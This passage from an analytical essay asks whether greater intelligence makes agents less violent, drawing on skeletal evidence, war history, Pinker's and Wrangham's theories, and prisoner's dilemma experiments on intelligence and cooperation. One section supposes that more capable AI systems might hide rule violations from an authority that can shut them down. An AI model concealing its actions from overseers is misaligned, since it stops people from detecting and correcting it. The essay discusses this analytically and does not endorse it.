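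Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* summarizes a recent review of skeletal studies by Eisner and Peng. In several regions violence rose and fell repeatedly, and some of the highest rates of injury come from civil wars and collapsing empires. In the southern Andes, settled communities without a state had the lowest rates. The review also cites an analysis of South American skeletons from before European contact, in which men and women had similar rates of violent injury in egalitarian societies, but men had clearly higher rates in states with armies. Armies may have shifted some of the danger onto men as well as onto foreigners.

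Societies without a state can also stay violent for a very long time. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* describes 10,000 years of violence in northern Chile among small groups that never developed a central government, and suggests that the violence persisted because they lacked one. But lethal violence there increased sharply partway through, while the political system stayed the same, so something other than the absence of a state must have caused the increase.

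### Did war make societies safer?

If states do reduce violence, war may be much of the reason. The historian Ian Morris argues in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that winners of wars absorbed losers into larger societies, whose rulers then suppressed fighting among their subjects, partly because killing left fewer people to tax. He claims that over thousands of years this process made people safer and richer, but not that conquerors meant well or that every war had this result, since some wars broke large societies apart.

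Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, reached a related conclusion in *Ultrasociety* (2016). He asks how people came to cooperate in groups of millions, when each person could do better by letting others pay the taxes and fight the battles. He argues that competition between societies, through war, produced this cooperation. A society whose members cooperate can defeat one whose members don't, and its customs and institutions then spread.

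The sociologist Siniša Malešević is much more pessimistic about the growth of organization. His book *The Rise of Organised Brutality* (2017) argues that people aren't naturally good at sustained violence, and that large-scale killing requires both bureaucracies to recruit, supply and discipline the killers and ideologies to justify the killing. States have become steadily better at all of this. A modern government whose streets are peaceful may still be able to mobilize millions of people within months, so peace at home doesn't show that the government has become less violent.

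Rutar's figures support Morris on the average and Malešević on the extremes. Even in the worst 15-year period of the twentieth century, war deaths averaged 175 per 100,000 people a year, which is less than Thomson and Halstead's skeletal estimate of 277 violent deaths per 100,000 among early farmers. But 175 is well above the estimates for nomadic foragers, and no band of foragers could have killed tens of millions of people, as large, organized societies did in the two world wars. An average of past deaths also leaves out the risk of a nuclear war, which several states are able to fight.

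Other evidence supports Malešević's emphasis on capacity. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) reports that wars have become steadily more frequent since 1870, although the spread of trade and democracy should have made countries less willing to fight. The paper looks for an explanation in countries' capacity to wage war. The number of wars can rise while the death rate falls if most of the wars are small, but the rise still counts against the idea that richer and better organized countries lose interest in fighting.

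A larger population does not bring peace without matching institutions either. *Population and Civil War* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson, 2017) used the medical advances of the 1940s as a natural experiment. Countries that had suffered most from infectious disease gained most from the new medicine, so their populations grew faster for reasons unrelated to their politics. Social conflict also increased more in those countries over the next 40 years.

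Morris and Turchin are probably right that war helped to build large states, and Morris is probably right that strong states often suppressed killing within their borders. It doesn't follow that war was the only way to build such states, or that it made people at the time better off. Villagers killed or enslaved by an army did not enjoy the safety that their conquerors' descendants did. For premise 2, the evidence favours organization over intelligence, particularly an authority strong enough to punish raiders.

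### Is cooperative skill good for everyone?

Dafoe and colleagues apply a broader version of this history to AI. They hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off overall. This ability, which they call cooperative competence, includes understanding others, communicating, making credible promises and building institutions. They don't assume that AI systems will develop better motives, since their field takes agents' basic preferences as given.

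They offer two theoretical arguments. The first is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. If enough people become better at cooperating, the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the side effects. The second is that gains in cooperation add up, while gains in coercion, which uses many of the same skills, should largely cancel out. If everyone gets better at making and resisting threats, nobody gains much of an advantage, just as two chess players who both take lessons gain little advantage over each other.

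Even when harm to outsiders is a side effect of cooperation, it can exceed the gains to those who cooperate. Suppose two firms agree to raise their prices and earn an extra 10 million dollars. Their customers pay that 10 million and lose another 3 million in value from purchases they no longer make, so firms and customers together are 3 million worse off. The first argument therefore needs evidence that most cooperation is unlike this, and Dafoe and colleagues agree that the argument's strength depends on the circumstances.

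The chess comparison works only if both players improve by about the same amount. A country that learns to coordinate its army ten years before its neighbour can conquer it in the meantime. Dafoe and colleagues admit that their argument is weaker for coercion that destroys wealth than for coercion that only transfers it. They reply that deterrence often cancels out destructive powers, and that the world hasn't suffered more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons. That record offers limited reassurance, because eight decades without a nuclear war would be unsurprising even if deterrence had made wars rarer but far deadlier.

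They list several dangers themselves. Criminals can use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trust each other. Greater unity in one country can threaten its rivals. Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. An agent that learns which of its messages others believe also learns how to deceive them, and the ability to make binding promises lets an agent make binding threats too.

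Cooperation may also be hard to separate from coercion and rivalry. Contracts work partly because courts punish those who break them, and many people think a functioning state needs a monopoly on force. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has been one of the greatest causes of the ability to cooperate, which is close to Turchin's view. They suggest that strong competition between groups might be a good way to train AI agents to cooperate, but warn that it could also train them to coerce.

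### The appeal to history

The third argument for the hypothesis is historical. Dafoe and colleagues write that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells combined into animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies. Human tribes gave way to cities, then to territorial states, then to larger states and eventually to globalization. They conclude that greater cooperative ability plausibly favours larger, more inclusive and more widely beneficial arrangements.

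This list contains only successes. Suppose 100 groups of tribes try to unite, and 80 of the unions collapse into civil war while 20 become lasting states. Someone who later studies only the surviving states will see 20 successes and no failures. To learn whether attempts at larger-scale cooperation usually help, we would also need to count the failures, many of which left no records. The skeletons from collapsing empires show how violent failure can be.

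Many of the successes were also conquests. Assyria grew through military campaigns, forced taxation and mass deportation, and measured by size, it was an advance on the city-states it absorbed. Its size shows that Assyrians cooperated well enough to defeat their neighbours, but not that the neighbours benefited. The word "effective" in the historical argument obscures this difference, because a large society can outcompete smaller ones while making most people worse off.

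Peace inside a unit can coexist with violence between units. A wolf can kill deer because its trillions of cells cooperate almost perfectly. States that had largely suppressed private warfare at home fought the two world wars against each other. Each merger of units removes some borders where fighting could occur, but until only one unit is left, it can also make the remaining fights larger.

Recent history doesn't fit the trend towards larger states either. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. War deaths per person fell substantially over the same period. A defender of the hypothesis could say that cooperation kept growing through trade and international institutions, which did expand. But that cooperation has no central ruler, so it isn't much like the pacification that kings achieved.

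### What would count as a state among AI systems?

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of institution that could help agents cooperate. In a decentralized one, such as a social norm or a custom of shunning cheats, the agents reward and punish each other. A centralized one has an authority that can set the rules for everyone. A state is a centralized institution that can also use force against those who disobey. For AI systems, the equivalent of force could be shutting a system down, deleting it or cutting off its computing power and money.

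Such an authority would have to notice violations as well as punish them. In the game with two villages, a king's fine of 3 was enough to stop raiding because he caught every raider. If he catches only some of them, raiding a peaceful neighbour yields 5 minus the expected fine (the fine times the chance of being caught), while keeping the peace yields 3. A fine of 3 then works only if he catches more than two-thirds of raiders. If he catches one in ten, the fine has to be above 20. More capable AI systems might be better at hiding what they do, so an authority that could keep order among today's systems might fail with later ones unless it got better at detecting violations.

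A company could keep the peace among the agents that run on its computers, as a king does among his subjects. A government could do the same for every data centre in its territory, or a group of AI systems could enforce rules on its own members. A single AI system much stronger than the others could also keep them from fighting, but it might be too strong for anyone to punish. Reputation can discourage cheating without a ruler, since an agent that cheats risks losing its good name. Dafoe and colleagues note that a central authority can often improve reputation systems. For example, it could stop a cheat from coming back under a new name.

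Any of these arrangements could produce peace among AI systems with entirely selfish goals, as long as the authority stays in power, but they wouldn't determine how the authority treats outsiders. If two rival companies or governments each kept perfect order among their own AI agents, those agents could work together more effectively against the other side, and there would be no higher authority to keep the peace between the two rivals.

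## Did people become less violent because they reasoned better?

Pinker agrees that governments made people safer, but he also thinks people became less violent because they learned to reason better. If he is right, premise 2 doesn't have to rest on organization alone.

### Pinker's five causes

According to The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker credits five historical forces with the decline:

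- Government punishes attackers, which leaves people with less to gain by attacking and less need to take revenge.
- Commerce makes it cheaper to buy things than to plunder them, and makes other people worth more alive than dead.
- Women gained influence, and Pinker thinks this helped because men commit most violence.
- Literacy, travel and city life widened people's sympathies to include strangers.
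- People reasoned better and applied their reasoning to more of life.

These causes overlap. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) describes government, democracy, commerce and peacekeeping as products of human thought, which people worked out much as they worked out how to fight disease and hunger. Reasoning may therefore also contribute to the peace that courts enforce. But once a few clever people have invented courts, others can copy them without being any smarter than earlier generations.

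### How reasoning could lead to peace

Reasoning can remove a motive for killing by exposing a false belief. People who think that gods demand human sacrifice, or that Jews poison wells, lose a reason to kill when they stop believing it.

Reasoning can also change how people see a conflict. Big Think summarizes Pinker's view that abstract reasoning lets people detach themselves from their own experience and think in more general terms. In a feud between two families, for example, each family sees its killings as repayment for the last one. An outsider sees that both families lose a son every few years and that another killing won't end the feud. People who see it this way can treat the feud as a problem to solve, perhaps by finding a judge whom both families accept. Pinker reasons about war in the same way. Winners and losers tend to change places over time, so everyone would be better off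 if all sides disarmed, but it is difficult to get the other side to disarm at the same time. The two villages in the prisoner's dilemma face the same difficulty, which remains even when they understand it.

Pinker adds an argument from consistency. If I try to persuade you that it is bad for you to hurt me, my reason has to cover you as well, because "me" and "you" are logically interchangeable. So people who argue with each other about harm will move towards a general rule against it.

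This argument applies only to someone who needs to persuade. A slave owner with armed guards doesn't need to give his slaves a reason, and he could consistently hold that everyone should take whatever they can get. The New Atlantis calls Pinker's explanation "curiously gullible". Pinker compares the case against slavery to the discovery that DNA has four bases, which biologists were bound to make if they did their work properly. But nobody's income depended on the number of bases in DNA, while many people grew rich from slavery.

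### Rising test scores

Pinker cites the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, as evidence that reasoning has improved. James Flynn noticed in the 1980s that test companies kept having to reset their scales because each generation got more questions right. Pinker says an average teenager today would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910, and an average person of 1910 would score 70 by today's. People improved most at abstract tasks, such as saying what two things have in common. Pinker thinks the most likely causes are longer and better schooling and the spread of work and leisure that involve symbols.

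Steven Pinker suggests that there was a "moral Flynn effect", in which people who could reason more abstractly turned away from violence. Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* quotes him as saying only that "the idea is not crazy". The essay goes further and argues that people who have learned to group dogs and rabbits as mammals have also become better at seeing members of other races as people like themselves.

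The timing of the decline fits poorly with the idea that better reasoning made people less violent. On Eisner's figures, the European homicide rate fell by a factor of 16 between the fifteenth century and the nineteenth, before intelligence tests existed. In the twentieth century, when test scores were rising, it fell by less than a further factor of two. Scores can't have been rising at the twentieth-century pace of 30 points a century since 1500, because the average European then would have scored below zero on today's scale. From about 1950 to the early 1990s, homicide rose across Western Europe while scores kept rising.

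Both world wars also happened while scores were rising, and some of the world's best-schooled nations fought them. War deaths are so heavy-tailed that these wars are only weak evidence against Pinker, and the peace since 1945 is only weak evidence for him.

Braumoeller has a different objection to explaining peace by people's attitudes. Countries interact in a complex system, so the outcome can't be predicted by looking at people or countries in isolation. Two governments that both dislike war can still arm out of fear of each other and end up fighting.

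### Elias and self-control

Pinker can reply that test scores are only one sign of better thinking, and that Europeans were learning restraint long before 1900. He takes the second point from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, who published *The Civilizing Process* in 1939. Elias argued that kings gradually took control of armed force, so a nobleman could no longer get ahead by fighting his neighbours and had to win favour at court, which took manners and patience. Trade meanwhile made people depend on more strangers, so losing their tempers did them more harm. People came to restrain themselves even when nobody was watching, and the habit spread from the court to everyone else.

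Elias worked from etiquette books and histories, without homicide statistics. In a passage of his book reproduced on Ellopos, Pinker credits Elias with the only theory that anticipated the decline in violence that historians later found. Spierenburg reports in *Violence and the civilizing process* that many scholars in the English-speaking world came to agree with Elias, while several German historians criticized his theory.

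The kind of violence that declined fits Elias's theory. Eisner finds that the decline came mainly from fewer fights between men in public, often over honour. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, the butcher Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and went on living a respectable life. By about 1530, Zurich's authorities had put the city's peace above the defence of honour.

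The evidence fits the part of the theory about kings less well. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants, yet they remained violent for centuries. Eisner suggests that trust in the state may matter more than its power to coerce.

In the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024), the historian Randolph Roth similarly argues that the key to low homicide is successful nation building. He also notes that American homicide rates were already rising from 2015, five years before the pandemic. People's intelligence can't have changed much in so short a time. Eisner cites Roth's earlier research on New England, where homicide dropped sharply between 1630 and 1800. Better courts, policing and economic conditions did not explain the sudden decline,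 which coincided with a surge of Protestant and racial solidarity as the colonists united against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king. If that solidarity was the cause, the colonists killed each other less partly because they had common enemies.

### Books, numbers and the direction of cause

Researchers can't measure the self-control of people who lived in 1500, so they have looked for substitutes. In the lecture slides *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, Eisner tests the idea that reading trained people in self-control. He compares the number of books printed per 1,000 inhabitants with the homicide rate in European regions between 1450 and 1800. Homicide was lower in places and periods with higher book production, which statistically accounts for 54 percent of the variation in homicide (with both on logarithmic scales).

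That is a strong correlation, but book production rose over these centuries while homicide fell, and any two things that change steadily over the same period will be correlated. Trade and wealth also grew, and courts became stronger. To explain the later rise in violence, Eisner proposes in the slides that Western culture moved away from self-control and discipline after about 1960 and back towards them from the 1990s. If he is right, people can lose the habit of restraint within a generation, even while their test scores are rising.

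Peace may also lead to more learning. In *Elite Violence and Elite Numeracy in Europe from 500 to 1900 CE*, Keywood and Baten (2019) estimated the numeracy of ruling elites from the share of rulers whose birth year was recorded. This measure is indirect, but across eleven European countries it correlates at 0.67 with the number of manuscripts that monasteries kept. They measured violence by the share of rulers who died in battle or were murdered.

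Numeracy was higher where fewer rulers died violently. Keywood and Baten then used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of violence on numeracy, and concluded that violence held learning back. They attribute the growth in numeracy since the High Middle Ages at least partly to declining violence. Noble families in dangerous times had good reason to teach their sons to fight rather than do arithmetic, and less reason to pay for a long education that a boy might not live to use. Students also couldn't travel safely to schools. The length of a king's reign had no relationship with whether his birth year is known, which is evidence against the possibility that chroniclers had less time to record the births of kings who were soon murdered.

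Baten and Alexopoulou (2022), in *Elite violence and elite numeracy in Africa*, report that numeracy and the absence of violence among rulers also developed together in sub-Saharan Africa. Learning and peace probably helped each other in both places. But if the correlation arises partly because peace makes people better educated, it overstates how much education makes people peaceful. The same caution applies to Pinker's point that countries with better-educated populations have fewer civil wars, since civil wars close schools.

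### The same brains throughout

Pinker does not think people evolved to be less violent during the decline he describes. According to a World Bank report on one of his talks, he said there hasn't been enough time to breed violence out of humans, and he attributed peace to institutions and norms. Six centuries is only about 24 generations, and several of the declines he describes took only decades.

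Pinker argues that the same brains can behave so differently because the urge to hurt people doesn't build up like hunger until it has to be satisfied. He compares it to the fear of snakes, which someone can be born with but will never feel if they never meet a snake. Similarly, someone who lives an orderly life without serious threats or insults may never feel the urge to attack, even though the motives for plunder, dominance, revenge and ideological killing are still there.

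The biggest problem with using the historical record to predict what more intelligent agents will do is that people's brains were practically the same throughout. A farmer who gets a better harvest from the same seed after adding fertilizer learns very little about seeds. Similarly, comparing Europeans of 1450 with Europeans of 1950 shows what courts, schools, books and trade do to human brains, but it doesn't compare a less intelligent kind of agent with a more intelligent one.

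The Flynn effect doesn't fill the gap. Pinker himself notes that the gains are in abstract reasoning and not in general intelligence, the inherited factor behind all the mental abilities that the tests measure. His examples also suggest that much of the change came from teaching. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt, plainly an intelligent man, who believed that the saying "the only good Indian is a dead Indian" was true of nine out of ten. Schoolchildren now reject that view because adults have explained the reasons against it, which Pinker calls guided reasoning. Such knowledge could well make people gentler, but people already have empathy, a sense of fairness and a fear of being hurt. We can't assume that it would have the same effect on a mind without them.

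### Two kinds of aggression

To compare different kinds of agent, we have to go back to evolution. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019): reactive aggression, which is impulsive, like a punch thrown after an insult, and proactive aggression, which is planned, like an ambush. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), he explained that both involve the same parts of the brain but that the wiring between those parts differs, so natural selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats that are high in proactive and low in reactive aggression, the combination he thinks humans evolved.

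*Two types of aggression in human evolution*, a summary of his view, and his interview in The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression* give this picture of humans and their closest relatives:

| | Reactive aggression | Proactive aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Low | High |
| Chimpanzees | High | High |
| Bonobos | Lower than chimpanzees | Low or uncertain |

Humans are the most intelligent apes, but they are less violent than chimpanzees mainly within their own groups. Wrangham reports that people fight within their groups between a hundred and a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do. But nomadic foragers die in fights between groups at rates of the same order of magnitude as chimpanzees do.

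Wrangham's explanation is that humans domesticated themselves. Tame animals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth, less difference between the sexes and smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Foxes and mink bred only for tameness developed several traits of this kind. Human fossils show similar changes, beginning with short-faced, small-toothed people at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 315,000 years ago. Human brains shrank only near the end of the ice age, and researchers disagree about what that means. But if the comparison with tame animals holds, bigger brains did not help make our ancestors gentler.

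Wrangham reviews nine possible reasons for the change. One is that species with bigger brains have more self-control. He objects that this doesn't explain what stopped violent males from having more offspring. In most primates that live in groups with several males, the strongest fighter becomes the alpha male and fathers the most young, so a male who restrained himself would leave fewer descendants.

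Wrangham thinks people became more docile because of language. A weaker male who attacked the alpha alone would probably lose, but several males who could talk could agree on a plan and kill him at little risk to themselves. Hot-tempered bullies then died young, and over thousands of generations their temperament became less common. Foragers in recent times have executed men who tried to dominate the group when milder measures failed. If Wrangham is right, people lost much of their reactive aggression because they became so good at planned violence. *Honor in the Wild* makes the related argument that the evolution of self-control reduced reactive aggression but increased our capacity for planned violence.

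This fits the pattern in European history, although the causes there were cultural. Homicide, which mostly came from quarrels, fell thirtyfold, but war, which takes planning, reached its highest recorded death rate in the twentieth century. An agent that never loses its temper may be safer to argue with, but it may be no less willing to kill when killing serves its goals.

The hypothesis has serious weaknesses. *Human Social Evolution* objects that nobody has shown that selection against aggression caused the changes in our skulls, which could instead have come from diet, climate or mate choice. Wrangham admits that the timing of language is speculative and that his explanation is hard to test. He also acknowledges, in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, that chimpanzees gang up on members of their own group and kill them, so he has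 to explain why such killings made humans docile but not chimpanzees. His distinction between the two kinds of aggression would still be useful if his account of how humans changed were wrong.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Bonobos have been the main supporting case for self-domestication. They are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and roughly as intelligent, but Konner's *How Early Humans Handled Aggression* (2019) describes them as "a radical contrast" to chimpanzees. On this view, female bonobos formed alliances against aggressive males and preferred gentler ones, and the males became less violent over time.

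Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested part of this story in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*. They observed 189 apes in 22 zoo groups, 13 of bonobos and 9 of chimpanzees, and recorded 3,243 acts of aggression, from charges to bites. They found no overall difference between the species, even when they counted only acts involving physical contact. The margin of error is wide enough that either species could be about twice as aggressive as the other.

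The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were nearly six times as aggressive as females, while male and female bonobos were about equal. Female bonobos also attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Groups of the same species varied widely, and two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos, as were two of the three least aggressive.

Field studies disagree about whether male bonobos or male chimpanzees are more aggressive. In one comparison, male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In another, male chimpanzees at a site in Uganda got into more physical fights than male bonobos at a different Congolese site.

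Bryon and colleagues conclude that their results don't support self-domestication in bonobos. But zoo groups never meet rival groups, so the study can't show how bonobos and chimpanzees treat outsiders. Most of the acts it counted were also far less severe than killing. In the wild, chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups, kill infants and sometimes join together to kill adults of their own group. Researchers have not reported infanticide or group killings within bonobo communities, and bonobo groups are generally more tolerant of each other than chimpanzee groups are. So the two species may squabble about equally often and still differ greatly in how often they kill.

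The proposed explanations for this difference involve food and alliances, not intelligence. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where food is more plentiful and evenly spread and they don't have to compete with gorillas for it, so females can stay together and defend each other against males. Chimpanzees in many places compete harder for scattered food, which favours alliances of males. These are only two species, and researchers still disagree about the causes, but two apes with similar minds seem to have ended up with very different records of killing because of where they lived and who their allies were.

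## Do more intelligent people cooperate more in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers can compare people who differ in intelligence but live at the same time and play by the same rules. The most thorough of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, played for real money over many rounds. People who score high on reasoning tests often cooperate more in these games, but only when the rules make cooperation profitable.

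### When repetition makes cooperation pay

As with the two villages, players can benefit from cooperating if they may meet again, because a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. The villages' strategy, which game theorists call grim trigger, is to end cooperation for good after one defection.

Let *R* be the reward each player gets when both cooperate, *T* the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *P* the punishment payoff when both defect, and *p* the chance of another round. The same sums as for the villages show that cooperating with a grim trigger player is at least as good as defecting when

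*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the villages, the minimum *p* was (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The main experiment on intelligence is in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016). Players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. Cooperation can last if *p*, the chance of another round, is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. That chance was 0.75 in some sessions and 0.5 in others, far above the minimum.

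Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is also stable, so a player has to guess what the other will do. Against a constant defector, a player using grim trigger earns 13 points less than by defecting, all of it lost in the first round. Against another grim trigger player, grim trigger earns more than constant defection, by an average of 67 points when *p* is 0.75 and 21 when *p* is 0.5. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of meeting another grim trigger player is above 16 percent when *p* is 0.75, or above 38 percent when *p* is 0.5.

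### Students sorted by test score

Proto and colleagues recruited students, mostly at the University of Warwick, and gave them 30 puzzles from Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers did not explain how they had formed the groups, and almost no students guessed. Each student played a series of repeated games, each with a new, anonymous partner.

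In the longer game, which 130 students played, both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then climbed to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers and settled at about 40 percent among low scorers. In the shorter game, most sessions in both groups had little cooperation, though one of the four high-scoring sessions became steadily more cooperative. Proto and colleagues also estimated which strategies people were using in their last five games:

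| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer game (*p* = 0.75)** | | |
| Always defect | 4% | 44% |
| Cooperate, but respond to defection | 87% | 53% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 3% |
| **Shorter game (*p* = 0.5)** | | |
| Always defect | 60% | 77% |
| Cooperate, but respond to defection | 40% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 0% |

Most of the intelligent players chose constant defection in the shorter game, which they would not have done if they simply liked cooperating. Given how the others in their sessions were playing, constant defection earned them about as much as conditional cooperation did.

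### Why some games showed no gap

Proto and colleagues suspected that low scorers had trouble giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. They formed this idea after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, so they needed other games to test it.

In the stag hunt, two players get 48 each if both hunt the stag, while anyone who hunts a hare gets 25 for certain. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. If your partner is hunting the stag, you immediately lose 23 points by switching to the hare, so there is no temptation to switch. High and low scorers both soon learned to hunt the stag and kept doing so. To cooperate in another game, players had to take turns getting the higher of two payoffs. High scorers took turns more often, but the two groups earned about the same, and once a pair had begun to alternate, both groups kept to it equally well. The gap between high and low scorers returned when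 the researchers used a version in which players could compromise on 48 each, but either could get 52 by breaking the agreement.

The stag hunt is weaker evidence than the other two games because nearly everyone learned to cooperate in it, which left little room for a difference between high and low scorers. The temptations to defect were also small. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gained only 2 points over the 48 from cooperating, and high scorers might have cooperated less if the gain had been 20.

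### Errors and neglected goals

The groups differed most clearly just after both players had cooperated, when low scorers were more likely to defect. Defecting at that point is not part of any of the cooperative strategies. Proto and colleagues treat it as an error and compare it to goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In the classic test of goal neglect, people read out letters from the right side of a screen and are supposed to switch to the left when a minus sign appears, but low scorers more often ignore the sign.

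Such lapses were rare, but they add up. If each player has a 2 percent chance of lapsing in any round, two players have an 85 percent chance of getting through four rounds without a lapse. If each has an 8 percent chance, that falls to 51 percent. Each breakdown also makes the victim more suspicious of the next partner, so small differences between individuals can become large differences between groups.

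Calling these choices errors assumes that the players wanted to earn as much as possible over the whole game. Some may have defected on purpose, out of impatience or distrust. The reaction times support the researchers' interpretation, at least for high scorers, who took longer to defect than to cooperate, as if cooperation had become a habit. Low scorers took about the same time for both choices.

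High scorers showed little sign of having kinder motives. When some of the students were asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers. Proto and colleagues also sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end. Reasoning ability did more than agreeableness to sustain cooperation in this game.

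### Mixing high and low scorers

People outside a laboratory rarely deal only with others of similar ability. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the longer game with 214 people in Heidelberg, half in groups sorted by score and half in mixed groups. Cooperation again diverged between the sorted groups. Repeating the result matters because players in the same session influence each other, so the Warwick result rested on only four independent sessions of each kind.

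Mixing low and high scorers helped the low scorers and slightly hurt the high scorers. Compared with people in mixed groups over the first 20 games, those in low-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percent less and earned 5.6 points less per round, while those in high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percent more and earned 2.5 points more. In later games, mixing no longer hurt the high scorers but still helped the low scorers.

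High scorers were also less forgiving in mixed groups than among themselves, meaning they were less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players make mistakes and gradually adopt whichever strategies earn most. Forgiving a partner is worthwhile only if the partner then cooperates reliably. As mistakes become more common, forgiveness earns less, and if players got their moves wrong half the time, only constant defection would survive. So whether capable players cooperate can depend on how reliable the others are.

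The players in that study did not know each other's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that disclosing scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of the turn-taking game, high scorers also tried to force the outcome they liked best. These results count against premise 4, that peace among capable agents would extend to less capable ones, even though high scorers in the earlier study's mixed groups taught their partners to cooperate when they could gain by it.

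### Comparisons between universities and pairs

The economist Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008 using existing experiments. He took 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, run at American universities between 1959 and 2003, and compared their cooperation rates with each university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more for every 100 points on their university's average score. Pinker used the result to suggest that a society that gets smarter may also become more cooperative.

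Universities differ in more than their students' intelligence, including in wealth and how well students know each other. Hard work might also explain both higher scores and more cooperation, but Proto and colleagues' experiment makes that less likely. When they sorted students by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people did not want to risk being taken advantage of.

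*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) tested 167 individuals, who each played ten rounds with the same partner. A person's own intelligence test score did not predict how often that person cooperated, but a pair's average score predicted how often both did. Both players cooperated in 22 percent of rounds. If both had scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average player and one in the top sixth), the expected figure would have been about 32 percent. High scorers were no more likely than others to cooperate in the first round. They seemed more likely to keep cooperating after a good start, although this result rests on only 51 choices.

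These players knew that the tenth round was the last, so the threat of future punishment should not have worked. Two perfectly selfish players who each know that the other is selfish would defect in the tenth round. Cooperating in the ninth round then couldn't secure cooperation in the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. The higher-scoring pairs cooperated more anyway. They also earned somewhat more, though the evidence for this is weaker. If both players had followed the selfish reasoning and defected in every round, they would have earned less.

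The overall link between intelligence and cooperation is modest. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that in a 100-round game between twins, a pair's average intelligence correlated with its joint cooperation at 0.31, so differences in intelligence accounted for about a tenth of the variation in cooperation. In an older 150-round game, the correlation was 0.1, small enough to be due to chance.

### Games played once

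If intelligence helps people pursue their own interests, smarter players should defect more when they play only once. *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013) tested this on 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Each played once, anonymously, for the same payoffs as the two villages. Of those who scored at or below the median on a reasoning test, 53 percent cooperated, compared with 37 percent of those who scored above it. Each extra IQ point was associated with about 4 percent lower odds of cooperating.

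Kanazawa and Fontaine think our ancestors rarely had anonymous dealings with people they would never meet again, so people tend to treat a single game as part of a longer relationship. They argue that more intelligent people are better at noticing that it isn't. Some players made their choice facing a video of a man who seemed to be playing too but could not see them. Overall, 56 percent of these players cooperated, compared with 35 percent of those who faced a blank screen. The video seemed to affect only players with lower intelligence scores, but the sample was too small to confirm that.

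The main result is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 20 cooperators out of 38 and 11 out of 30, and a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The full analysis, which uses exact scores and adjusts for sex and the video, provides stronger evidence, but one small study isn't enough to answer the question.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. Trainee truck drivers each had 5 dollars, and the first to move could send the money to a partner, who could then send money back. The experimenter doubled any money sent in either direction. High scorers were more likely to send money first. As second movers, they returned more when they had received money and less when they hadn't. They played only once, so a purely selfish second mover would have kept everything. Kanazawa and Fontaine note that the link with sending money first was no longer statistically significant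 after allowing for high scorers' greater willingness to take risks. But willingness to take risks doesn't explain why high scorers gave money back when they had nothing more to gain.

So self-interest can't explain everything these people did. Most people care somewhat about fairness, and intelligence may help them act on that concern as well as on their wish for money.

### Crime and the step to machines

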